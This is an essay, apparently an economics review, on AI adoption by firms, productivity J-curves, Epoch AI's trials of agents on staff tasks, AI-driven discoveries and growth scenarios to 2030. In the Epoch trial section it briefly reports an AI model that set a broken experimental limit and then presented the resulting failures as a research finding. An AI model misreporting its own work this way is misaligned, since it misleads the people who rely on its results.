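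Firm size is another cause, because the headline Census figure is a share of businesses, most of which are small, and small businesses use AI less. Willison averaged six successive surveys up to early October and found that 40.7 per cent of businesses with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24 per cent in every size group below 50 employees.

Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 10 employees each and 10 firms with 500 each, and that 20 per cent of the small firms and 40 per cent of the large ones use AI. Then 22 of the 100 firms use it, but they employ 37 per cent of the workers. A survey that counts firms and one that counts employees would therefore correctly report very different rates of AI use.

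Firm size cannot explain the whole gap, since 69 and 88 per cent are far above the Census figure even for large firms. Executives who agree to answer questions about AI may be more interested in it than those who decline. The Census Bureau also asks only about the last two weeks, which leaves out occasional users. Ramp's records cover only businesses that use Ramp, and a payment shows that a firm has access to AI but not that anyone uses it.

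Health care businesses are slightly more likely than the average business to use AI, which is surprising because economists often use the field as an example of slow adoption. In early October, 27.6 per cent of them used it, counting providers of social assistance such as child care. Nursing and residential care homes used it at about half the rate of doctors' offices and similar practices. These figures do not show whether a doctor's office had changed how it treats patients or was only using AI to draft letters.

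### Widespread but light use

A business that tells the Census Bureau it uses AI may use it very little. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They did most of the analysis in June, when the Census figure was about 21 per cent. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two-thirds of executives used AI regularly, but executives' use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

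In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a national sample of Americans which tasks they used generative AI for. People used it in many occupations and for many tasks, but fewer than half of workers used it in most of them. People doing very similar work therefore often differed in whether they used AI.

The fact that some workers in a job use AI and others do not suggests that employees are mostly finding their own uses for it within unchanged procedures. If firms had rebuilt the job around AI, nearly everyone in it would have to use AI, and if AI were useless for the job, hardly anyone would. Some of the variation could have other causes, such as employers that forbid AI or differences in how much help workers need.

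The effect on jobs has been small too. Tabarrok reports that when the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026 how AI had affected total employment, 95.7 per cent of respondents reported no change, 2.3 per cent an increase and 2.0 per cent a decrease. We would expect this if firms had added AI to existing jobs, although a firm can also redesign its work and keep the same number of people.

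Light use of AI may not last, as Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, that near-daily use has more than doubled. More frequent use gives employees more chances to discover what AI can do in their jobs, but employers still have to turn those discoveries into procedures that others follow.

### Adoption, co-invention, internalisation and AI innovation

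A firm may buy a chatbot, build its own fraud detector and use an ordinary vision system in a way nobody has tried. Calling the firm an "AI adopter" hides these differences. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, therefore proposes classifying each application of AI separately, starting with whether the organisation bought or built the AI and whether anyone in its market already used AI that way.

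| | Others already use AI this way | The use is new to the market |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation buys the AI | Adoption: a law firm subscribes to a tool that checks contracts | Co-invention: a salmon farm uses ordinary image recognition to count sea lice |
| The organisation builds the AI | Internalisation: a public agency builds its own chatbot because its documents are too sensitive to share | AI innovation: a software firm trains the first large model on data from ships' sensors |

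The examples in the table are illustrations rather than reports of real projects. The same system can fall into two cells, because it may be AI innovation for the company that develops it and adoption for a customer.

Castellacci uses "co-invention" more narrowly than Bresnahan and Greenstein. A hospital might spend two years rebuilding its emergency department around a tool that other hospitals already have. Bresnahan and Greenstein would call that work co-invention, but in the table it counts as adoption. The table separates new uses from familiar ones but does not measure the effort a familiar use takes.

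A project at the accounting and consulting firm KPMG shows how hard it is to separate adapting AI from only using it. In 2025 KPMG gave its records of moving clients between computer systems to an AI assistant that the software company SAP sells with its business programs. The records included 200,000 pages of internal documents and a large collection of material from past projects. KPMG did not train a model, but its staff decided which of three million documents were worth including. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day.

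The case shows how a standard product can give one firm an advantage, since KPMG's competitors can buy the same assistant but not the archive. The project is clearly co-invention in Bresnahan and Greenstein's sense, though Castellacci finds it hard to say whether it is adoption, innovation or something in between. The results are less certain than they sound, because the case comes from a World Economic Forum collection of successful projects and the consultants estimated the time saved themselves.

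#### What organisations want from AI

Castellacci also sorts applications by purpose and by type of AI. Efficiency applications improve internal work, market applications serve customers (or citizens, for a public agency), and search applications help with research and invention. The types are generative AI; analytical AI, which makes predictions from structured data; and perceptual AI, which interprets images, sound and sensor readings. Combining all these distinctions gives 36 kinds of application.

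The largest source is a list of 3,611 AI applications that American federal agencies reported for 2025. Agencies must report the AI they use, so the list is close to complete. Only 1,140 entries had enough information for Castellacci to classify them by both purpose and type. The table gives the percentage of those 1,140 in each group.

| Type of AI | Efficiency | Market or public service | Search | Total |
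|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | 26.9 | 2.6 | 17.0 | 46.6 |
| Perceptual | 13.4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 16.5 |
| Generative | 31.5 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 36.9 |
| Total | 71.8 | 6.4 | 21.8 | 100 |

Castellacci classed about 72 per cent of the agencies' AI applications as aimed at efficiency, which fits the idea that organisations start by improving work they already do. But the figure depends heavily on the coding rules, which assigned purposes by the topic an agency had chosen and counted everything under health and medicine, law enforcement or emergency management as efficiency. A system that helps a doctor find growths during a colonoscopy therefore counts as efficiency, although its main purpose is presumably to improve patients' health. The analysis also leaves out entries that agencies classified as natural language processing or agentic AI, so the newest kinds of application are probably under-represented.

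The results for companies point less clearly towards efficiency. In the World Economic Forum collection, 54 per cent of 33 applications aimed at efficiency. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at American firms and found that productivity gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. This is consistent with the federal list, since an organisation can have many small efficiency projects and still get most of the value from a few new products, as happened with the web and the smartphone.

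#### The missing figure

None of the inventories records whether an application was new to its market, so we cannot work out from their entries how common co-invention is in Castellacci's sense. Among the applications for which the federal list gives a source, agencies bought 37 per cent, built 36 per cent themselves and used a mixture of contractors and their own staff for 27 per cent. The applications they bought could be almost all adoption or could include a great deal of co-invention.

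The lack of a record of novelty also makes the estimate for internalisation uncertain, because we cannot separate agencies that rebuilt a familiar tool from those that made something new. Castellacci counts most of the in-house 36 per cent as internalisation, since federal agencies do not sell AI and many of their systems resemble commercial ones. That is a reasonable guess, but the paper's examples of AI innovation include a system from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

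Researchers have also neglected the question. Castellacci reviewed 44 recent studies of AI in firms, 35 on adoption and nine on invention. None recorded whether a use was new to the firm or new to its market, and only four recorded what the AI was for. Patent data leave out firms that only buy AI, while the usual business surveys collect little information about what firms invent with it. Neither source covers well the work that is most important under the embedding view.

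Castellacci expects adoption for efficiency to be the most common kind of application, because novelty, in-house development and less predictable purposes all add to the cost. Moving from adoption to co-invention mainly requires people who know the business and can reorganise it, while internalisation requires AI specialists and computing equipment. Co-invention with generative AI needs the least technical skill of all the new uses but the most organisational skill, so cheaper models alone may do little to make it more common.

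### Which AI serves which part of a business

*Decoding AI* (Calvino and Fontanelli, 2026) uses nationally representative survey data on French firms for 2020 and 2022, when about 6 per cent of them used AI. The surveys covered seven AI technologies and six business functions, so they show in which functions firms used each technology.

| AI technology | Business functions it mainly served | Link with firm size |
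|---|---|---|
| Machine learning for data analysis | Many | Strong |
| Text mining | Many | Weak or absent |
| Automation and decision support | Many | Strong |
| Language generation | Commercial activities | Weak or absent |
| Image recognition | Production, research and development | Strong |
| Autonomous movement | Production, logistics | Strong |

Speech recognition, the seventh technology, had little or no link with firm size. Calvino and Fontanelli conclude that only the three AI technologies that served many functions have general-purpose characteristics. Firms that used the more specialised technologies often used these three as well. Each industry tended to apply AI to the functions closest to its main business.

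This supports the embedding view, because a firm needs different AI technology for its warehouse than for its sales department. It also helps explain why, in the American Census figures for 2026, businesses with one to four employees used AI slightly more than those with five to nineteen. Firms needed scale, data and equipment to benefit from image recognition or self-moving machines, but language technologies were about as accessible to small firms as to large ones.

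The French surveys predate the spread of ChatGPT, and these technologies now overlap more. One language model can extract facts from documents, write a reply and help to analyse a spreadsheet, so a new survey would probably no longer show language generation as a specialised tool for commercial work. The need for good records has probably changed less, since Calvino and Fontanelli found that firms with cloud computing and company-wide business software were more likely to use most kinds of AI.

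### The productivity J-curve

Adaptation can lower a firm's measured productivity before raising it, a pattern the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. When employees spend time retraining, sorting records and planning new procedures, statisticians count their hours as input but do not count what they create as output, so measured productivity falls. It rises once the new procedures work and output increases.

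Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce goods worth $100,000 a year. Ten of them spend the first year adapting AI instead of producing goods, and five spend the second year doing so. If the project succeeds, each person producing goods makes 4 per cent more than the original amount in the second year and 8 per cent more from the third year on. If it fails, each still makes $100,000 worth. The last column shows the value of the reorganisation, counted as $100,000 for each person who spent a year on it.

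| Year | Employees adapting AI | Measured output per employee, success | Measured output per employee, failure | Success, counting the reorganisation as output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 10 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 5 | $98,800 | $95,000 | $103,800 |
| 3 | 0 | $108,000 | $100,000 | $108,000 |

The successful firm gives up $1.12 million of goods over the first two years and gains $800,000 a year after that, so its total gains exceed its losses in year 4. The usual statistics first understate its progress and then overstate it. Between years 2 and 3, measured productivity rises by about 9 per cent, but only 4 per cent when the reorganisation is included.

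In year 1 the success and the failure look identical, because productivity falls both when an investment follows the J-curve and when the firm has wasted its money. People can use the theory to excuse any disappointing result unless its supporters say how large the dip should be and when it should end.

#### Evidence from firms

Some firm-level evidence fits the curve. Calvino and Fontanelli note that studies, including work by McElheran and colleagues, have found weak or even negative effects on productivity in the early stages of adoption. They also cite evidence that French firms with their own AI capabilities gained early, while productivity growth was more volatile in firms without them. If adapting AI is the expensive part, firms that already have people who can do it should see the smallest dip in productivity.

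AI users may be more productive simply because better firms adopt AI first. Calvino and Fontanelli report that in several OECD countries the productivity advantage of AI users mostly disappeared once researchers accounted for firms' other digital capabilities. A German study found that AI raised productivity, but an American one found no significant link. Castellacci cites another paper by Calvino and Fontanelli that adjusted for differences in the kinds of firms that develop or buy AI. After the adjustment, firms that developed AI still had a productivity advantage, but firms that bought it did not. Buying AI without adapting it much apparently brought little benefit, although this result does not show that buyers would have gained by adapting it more.

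The survey by Yotzov and colleagues fits the J-curve badly, at least for the typical firm. The curve predicts a dip in productivity at firms that invest heavily in adaptation, but nine in ten executives said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Even if every employee spent 1.5 hours a week learning to use AI and produced nothing in that time, output per employee would fall by less than 4 per cent. At this level of use, most firms have probably not begun the heavy investment that the curve describes.

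The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, with output up 0.8 per cent and employment down 0.7 per cent. Employees expect employment to rise by 0.5 per cent. These forecasts show that managers believe AI's benefits will come later, but they could believe that whether or not the J-curve is right.

Baslandze and colleagues found a more positive view among American executives, who reported that AI had already raised productivity. The gains the researchers could measure were smaller than those the executives perceived. The gap could come from unmeasured spending on adaptation, executives' enthusiasm, or quality improvements that do not show up in sales.

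Economy-wide figures are no more decisive. In March 2026, Imas argued in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a large upward revision to the aggregate data showed signs of gains from AI. Carollo and colleagues accept that American productivity growth has picked up, but think the reasons mostly predate generative AI. They estimate that AI has had a small effect so far and expect it to grow. Their explanation is more convincing for now, because most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so it is unlikely to have caused a large change in productivity across the economy.

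### Do general agents need less adaptation?

This evidence might soon be out of date if AI agents can adapt themselves to a workplace. Earlier software did only what its developers had planned, so each firm had to fit the software to its own procedures. In principle, a firm could give a general agent access to its documents and programs, explain the job and leave the rest to the agent.

The best evidence for this idea comes from programming. Coding agents have spread quickly, and Stewart reports that OpenAI's spending on AI coding is rising sharply. A programmer can start using a coding agent in an afternoon, without waiting for the company to reorganise.

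But software was unusually well prepared. Long before coding agents existed, programmers kept their work in digital files, ran automatic tests that caught many mistakes, and saved old versions so that they could undo bad changes. They can also adapt a new tool themselves, which a nurse or a warehouse manager usually cannot do. Coding agents may have needed little new adaptation because programmers had already done so much of it, as Amazon and Google had when they first applied AI. Another reason OpenAI is a weak test is that it was using its own AI product.

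#### Epoch AI's trial

Epoch AI has tested agents on more varied work by giving them tasks from its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. They had to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch then graded their work against a list of requirements it would apply to an employee's work.

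*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all their attempts. In November Epoch tested six models again, including two newer ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard tests.

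A model can meet most of a task's requirements and still almost never complete the whole task. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65 per cent chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only 1.3 per cent of the time. At 82 per cent it succeeds about one time in seven, at 95 per cent six times in ten, and at 99 per cent nine times in ten. Real errors tend to occur together, so these numbers are only a guide, but they illustrate how years of improvement could have little effect on whole tasks before the completion rate suddenly rises.

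In the MIT study that Fortune (2026) describes, researchers rated AI's work from 1 to 9. In late 2025, models reached 7, meaning useful without any edits, on about 65 per cent of tasks, but the chance of a 9, for superior work, never rose above 50 per cent. Epoch's best models in October met 65 per cent of the requirements, rather than 65 per cent of tasks, and completed no task. AI can therefore look ready for most work or for none of it, depending on the tasks and the quality required.

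Epoch's result also depends partly on how it chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A test that drops tasks once models can do them understates how useful AI is. The trial also covers only one small research organisation. A draft that fails Epoch's standard may still save time, for example if writing a report takes four hours but checking and correcting an AI draft takes two and a half.

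Adaptation could have fixed one of two mistakes from the October round, but not the other. In a design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. A template or written style guide might have helped, and preparing one would be a small piece of co-invention. In a research task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs in its experiment could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. This mistake came from misjudging its own experiment, not from lacking knowledge of Epoch's procedures.

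The trial is therefore evidence that a firm cannot hand whole jobs to a general agent without preparation. It is weaker evidence that agents mainly need local adaptation, since part of the problem was poor judgement. If the October and November rounds are comparable, that part may shrink quickly, because the highest average rose from 65 to 82 per cent between them.

### Slow adaptation or limited usefulness

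Low use and small gains have two possible explanations. AI may already be good enough to do much more work than it does, and firms may be slow to reorganise around it, as factory owners were with the electric motor. Or firms may be right to use it lightly because it still makes too many mistakes on the tasks that matter to them. Either explanation fits today's survey results, but under the first, productivity would rise if firms reorganised their work, while under the second, AI would have to become more reliable first.

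An experiment could separate the effect of a better AI model from the effect of redesigning work. Researchers would randomly assign similar offices, all using the same older model, to four groups. The first group would carry on as before, the second would get a better model, the third would get help redesigning its work, and the fourth would get both. The invented figures below show the gain in output per employee compared with the first group.

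| What holds firms back | Better model only | Redesign only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adaptation | 1% | 8% | 10% |
| Limited usefulness | 8% | 1% | 10% |
| Each depends on the other | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The third row is closest to the 1995 model, in which better technology and application work raise each other's value. The experiment would also need some offices that redesign their work without AI, because a good reorganisation can raise productivity by itself. It would have to outlast the dip in the J-curve, and by then both models might be obsolete.

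Ordinary business records could provide a quicker test. A new model usually reaches all its customers at about the same time, whether or not they have prepared. If productivity then rises equally in firms that have reorganised and firms that have not, the model's quality was the main limit. If it rises mostly in the reorganised firms, the others are missing gains because they have not adapted. Researchers would also need to compare the firms' earlier trends, since well-managed firms may grow faster anyway.

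Bick and colleagues found that AI use varies among people in similar jobs. An employer could also test why, by giving training and permission to use AI to randomly chosen employees who do not use it. If they soon gained as much as colleagues who had chosen AI for themselves, habit or company rules had probably held them back. If they gained little and went back to their old methods, they may have had good reasons for not using it.

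Better records from federal agencies would also help. Agencies already describe each AI application to the government, and they could add whether anyone had used AI for the same purpose before, which procedures the agency changed, and whether it still uses the application a year later. The first answer would give the missing figure for co-invention in Castellacci's sense. The other two would show whether agencies abandon applications more often when they leave the surrounding work unchanged than when they reorganise it.

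## Whether faster invention pays off without application work

Most organisations still use AI lightly, but in some fields of research it has already solved problems that researchers had failed to solve for decades. If faster invention could raise output without much work in other industries, we would expect to see the gains in these fields first.

### Discoveries that a computer can check

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of getting a single number from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both combine a huge number of products, and the only difference is that the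 determinant subtracts some of them. The subtractions make shortcuts possible, so a computer can find the determinant of a 100-by-100 table in under a million steps, while the usual method for the permanent would take more than 10³⁰. The proofs establish that the permanent has no efficient shortcut among methods built from additions and multiplications. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

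A day later OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). Both concern linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits, such as how much of each fuel a refinery should make from the crude oil it has. Earlier algorithms that were efficient on every problem could need more steps when the data had more digits. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, which means that the number of arithmetic steps it needs grows at most polynomially with the number of quantities and constraints, however many digits the data has.

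The second result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. We can picture the plans that satisfy the limits as a many-sided solid, with a best plan at one of its corners. The simplex method, which dates from the 1940s, finds that corner by moving along the edges. The conjecture was that a fairly short route along the edges always exists. Because the conjecture is false, no rule for choosing the next edge can make the simplex method fast from every starting corner.

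None of these results needed a laboratory or a customer. When a proof is written in Lean, an AI system can quickly check whether a step is valid and try another if it is not. This helps explain why AI has advanced so fast in mathematics.

The results are important, but they have little immediate effect on output. A programmer who learns that there is no shortcut for computing the permanent may stop looking for one, but the result has little other practical effect. The linear programming algorithm has more obvious uses, since airlines and refineries solve such problems every day. But their present software is already fast on most real problems, and an algorithm with a better worst-case guarantee is not necessarily faster on them. Someone has to write an efficient version of the new algorithm, compare it with existing software and build it into a planning system. The airline then has to find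 a use for the time it saves. AI research is the main exception, because a company that discovers a better way to train models can use it in its own next model.

### From a predicted molecule to a medicine

Drug research has an extra problem, because nobody can check on a computer alone whether a medicine works. One example is rentosertib, a possible treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a protein to target and to design a molecule that would block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that getting from the choice of protein to a molecule worth developing as a drug took about 18 months.

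Insilico had that molecule by early 2021 and began testing it in people late that year. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, by Xu, Ren and colleagues, reported the first results in patients with the disease in June 2025. Seventy-one patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air they could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres on the placebo. These results were encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. The design stage had taken a year and a half, while testing in people had already taken about three and a half years, with larger trials still to come.

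This is a normal pace for a new drug. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, published averages for 2011 to 2020 in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021).

| Stage | Average time | Drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I: safety, in a small group | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II: first evidence of benefit | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III: large comparison | 3.3 years | 58% |
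| Review by the regulator | 1.3 years | 91% |
| All stages | 10.5 years | 7.9% |

Suppose the work before these stages usually takes five years, so the whole process takes 15.5 years. If AI cuts the first part to 18 months, the total falls to 12 years. Even if AI did that part instantly, the process would still take 10.5 years, so drugs would arrive only about 1.5 times as fast. In the earlier example, where AI does 80 per cent of a project's work, the limit was a fivefold speedup.

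AI could help more by choosing better drugs than by choosing them sooner. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs passed Phase I and about 40 per cent passed Phase II. If these rates held and pass rates in the later stages stayed the same, about 18 per cent of the drugs that entered trials would reach patients, more than twice the usual share. But the Phase II figure comes from only about ten drugs, and Phase II is the first stage in which a drug has to show some benefit. The high pass rate in Phase I mostly shows that AI is good at designing molecules that people can tolerate.

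Another way to save time is to find new uses for existing medicines. Robin, an AI system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, did this for the dry form of macular degeneration, an eye disease that blinds many older people. It proposed ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Robin read the literature, refined hypotheses and interpreted data in hours, when this would usually take a team weeks or months. Years of use in glaucoma patients should also shorten the safety work. Researchers would still have to follow people with macular degeneration long enough to see whether the drug slows the loss of sight, and then persuade doctors to prescribe it and insurers to pay for it.

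### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

If AI speeds up some stages of research more than others, unfinished work should pile up before the slower stages. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, suggests that this is happening. It surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they spent most of this time on more research. Many more of them reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses than a shrinking one. They also reported a shift towards safer questions and a lot of time spent checking what AI produced.

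A scientist who can do 45 hours of work in 38 and spends the seven hours saved on more research could get about 18 per cent more done. If research effort rose by 18 per cent throughout the economy, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 6 per cent larger, according to the growth model of Aghion and colleagues with the value that Jones and Tonetti use for how quickly ideas become harder to find. This assumes that scientists can turn the extra hours into results. If the laboratory's equipment is already busy all week, the extra hours may only add to the list of things to test.

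The survey has limits because people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. AI also may not have caused a growing backlog, since scientists had more ideas than they could test long before AI. But other evidence points the same way. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific use. Of those who answered a survey, 98 per cent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most.

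A long list of hypotheses is valuable if someone can tell which ones to test. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and one in ten is right, so it averages one discovery a month. AI then doubles the supply to 20 a month, with one in ten still right. If the laboratory picks ten at random, it still averages one discovery a month, and its backlog grows by ten. If it could rank them perfectly, it would average two. If the ranking put each correct hypothesis in the top half 80 per cent of the time, the laboratory would average 1.6.

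Ranking ideas also uses resources. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that every model call and simulation takes money and energy, so an AI research system has to select which ideas get more computing before anyone decides which to test in a laboratory. Google's Co-Scientist proposes biomedical hypotheses and ranks them by having AI agents debate, but human experts still chose which ones to test in the laboratory.

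Microsoft's search for a new battery electrolyte, the material that carries charge between a battery's two ends, shows how well ranking can work. AI models reduced 32.6 million hypothetical materials to about 500,000. Further AI models and physics simulations cut these to about 800 and then to 150. A last round of AI predictions and expert judgement left 18 for the laboratory. The process took less than nine months, instead of the usual years. Computers can predict many properties of a material from known physics, so Microsoft could reject nearly all the candidates without making them. Nobody can yet predict from known physics whether a drug will help a patient. And even for the electrolyte, Microsoft ended up with one successful material and a patent application. A battery maker would still have to learn to produce it cheaply and show that the finished battery was safe.

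Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery still depends on kinds of work that AI may not yet do very well. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, in Scientific American, likewise emphasises that AI has helped less in the laboratory. Universities could partly address this by buying more equipment or building automated laboratories, but testing whether a treatment still works after two years would still take at least two years. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and research funders.

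### Whether firms that install AI invent more

These studies rely on what scientists report or on how they use a chatbot. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, instead look at what companies invented after they installed AI. Their sample covers 2,600 publicly listed American firms outside finance and 791,040 patents that the firms applied for between 2011 and 2021 and later received. They date each firm's adoption from records of when its offices and plants installed AI products, so they don't have to infer it from job advertisements.

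Acharya and colleagues compare the change in patenting at firms that installed AI in a given year with the change at firms that had not yet done so. For example, if patents rose from 20 to 26 a year at the adopters and from 20 to 22 at the others, the estimated effect would be four patents a year. The comparison removes any permanent difference between firms and any trend that affects all of them. The estimate would still be wrong if adopters were already improving faster, but the study found that innovation rose only after adoption. The results were similar when the researchers used firms' links in 2010 to universities strong in AI, which should make adoption easier without directly affecting later inventions.

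Adopters later patented more than other firms. Their new patents received more citations from other inventors and covered more varied fields, but a larger share built on what the firm already knew. The effect extended beyond AI patents. It was stronger at firms with a narrow range of business, perhaps because their data are more consistent, but no stronger at large firms or in high-tech industries.

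Productivity at adopters rose by about 8.87 per cent relative to non-adopters, but the effect on aggregate productivity was only about 0.61 per cent in a typical year after adoption. One reason is that productivity fell at non-adopters, which widened the gap without adding to total output. If adopters gained 5 per cent and non-adopters lost 3.87 per cent, for instance, the gap would be 8.87 points. Acharya and colleagues think competition may explain the fall.

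This is some of the best evidence that AI works as a method of invention in ordinary companies. Adopters' operating costs hardly changed, so their productivity gain probably did not come mainly from doing the same work more cheaply. But besides adopting AI, these firms spent more on research, hired more inventors, including people with AI skills, and formed larger teams with a wider range of knowledge. These changes are co-invention in Bresnahan and Greenstein's sense, and the study cannot show what would have happened without them. Some of the extra patents must come from having more inventors, although output per inventor also rose. The data end before ChatGPT, so they describe an earlier generation of AI that probably needed more specialists.

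### Three scenarios for 2030

Carollo and colleagues find only small effects of AI on aggregate productivity so far, so any claim about a surge in growth is a prediction. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes what would have to happen for growth to surge by 2030. It presents three scenarios for the American economy and assigns no probabilities to them.

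| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
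| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The third row is the product of the first two. Without AI, the economy would grow by 2 per cent a year. For comparison, growth during the internet boom of the 1990s peaked at 4.7 per cent in 1999.

Korinek and colleagues estimate the productivity gain by multiplying the share of work done with AI by the gain on that work (expressed as a logarithm), and then by 0.6, workers' share of national income. In the substantial scenario this gives 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or about 3 per cent. GDP rises by more than that because machines take over work from people and investors build more machines. In the extreme scenario the stock of capital (including buildings, machines and computers) ends up 56 per cent larger than it would have been. If capital were much harder to expand, GDP in that scenario would rise by 21 per cent instead of 32.

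Faster invention contributes almost nothing to these figures. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 per cent larger than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that the share of national income spent on research rises slowly and that AI does not affect it, so when AI raises GDP by about a third, the research budget also rises by about a third. If the budget stayed at that level, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 per cent larger, but this would take decades. Experiments and other physical tasks continue to hold research back.

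They call this result surprising and think it probably understates the effect, because research in their model does not speed up automation. Davidson and colleagues included feedback of that kind and got explosive growth. The 2030 scenarios already include any help that AI gives to AI research in their assumptions about how capable AI becomes. They therefore do not rule out a large effect from invention, but they show that growth could reach 15 per cent without much invention outside AI if people put AI to work quickly enough.

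### The argument against double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think economic growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4 to 5 per cent is a more reasonable expectation. They hold this view even though they describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. Imas also co-led the survey of scientists.

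Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how rich a country will be before thinking about its growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 per cent a year, which would already be remarkable. One that grows by 16.6 per cent a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. Moll and Imas suspect that many people who forecast such rates have not thought about what those rates imply. They have also bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033, and they would lose if the pace of the extreme scenario lasted for a full year.

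They accept that standard growth theory allows explosive growth, because machines that replace workers remove the labour shortage that normally limits it. But they argue that in practice this would require five conditions to hold together. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues reaches double-digit growth without meeting all five.

| Condition in Moll and Imas | Extreme scenario in Korinek and colleagues |
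|---|---|
| Fast automation across the whole economy | AI does 30% of all work by 2030, all of it in office and professional jobs |
| High spending continues on what AI automates | Spending shifts towards work that AI cannot do |
| People buy the extra output and firms invest to make it | Buyers are always available, and capital grows by 56% |
| No AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy value | Not considered |
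| AI research makes technology advance explosively | The stock of ideas grows by only 0.6% more |

A short burst of growth therefore does not require the fifth condition, though sustaining double-digit growth for decades probably would. The first condition is too strict in the short run, because the scenario does not affect builders, nurses' aides and electricians.

The second condition is more persuasive. An economy might spend half its money on things AI can make and half on things it cannot, such as home care. If output of the first kind grows by 30 per cent a year and output of the second by 1 per cent, the economy grows by 15.5 per cent. If the first kind then becomes so cheap that people spend only a fifth of their money on it, growth falls to 6.8 per cent, even though AI is improving as fast as before. Korinek and colleagues include this effect, but their scenarios end in 2030, after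 it has had only a few years to build up.

The scenarios do not fully cover the third condition because, as Korinek and colleagues acknowledge, their model has no way for job losses to reduce demand. In the extreme case, workers as a group earn about the same in 2030 as they would have without AI, so nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital, who would have to spend or invest it for the economy to sell what it can produce. Coyle's related criticism of the scenarios is that economists who study AI nearly always ask how much more it could help people produce and seldom ask what the extra output would be for.

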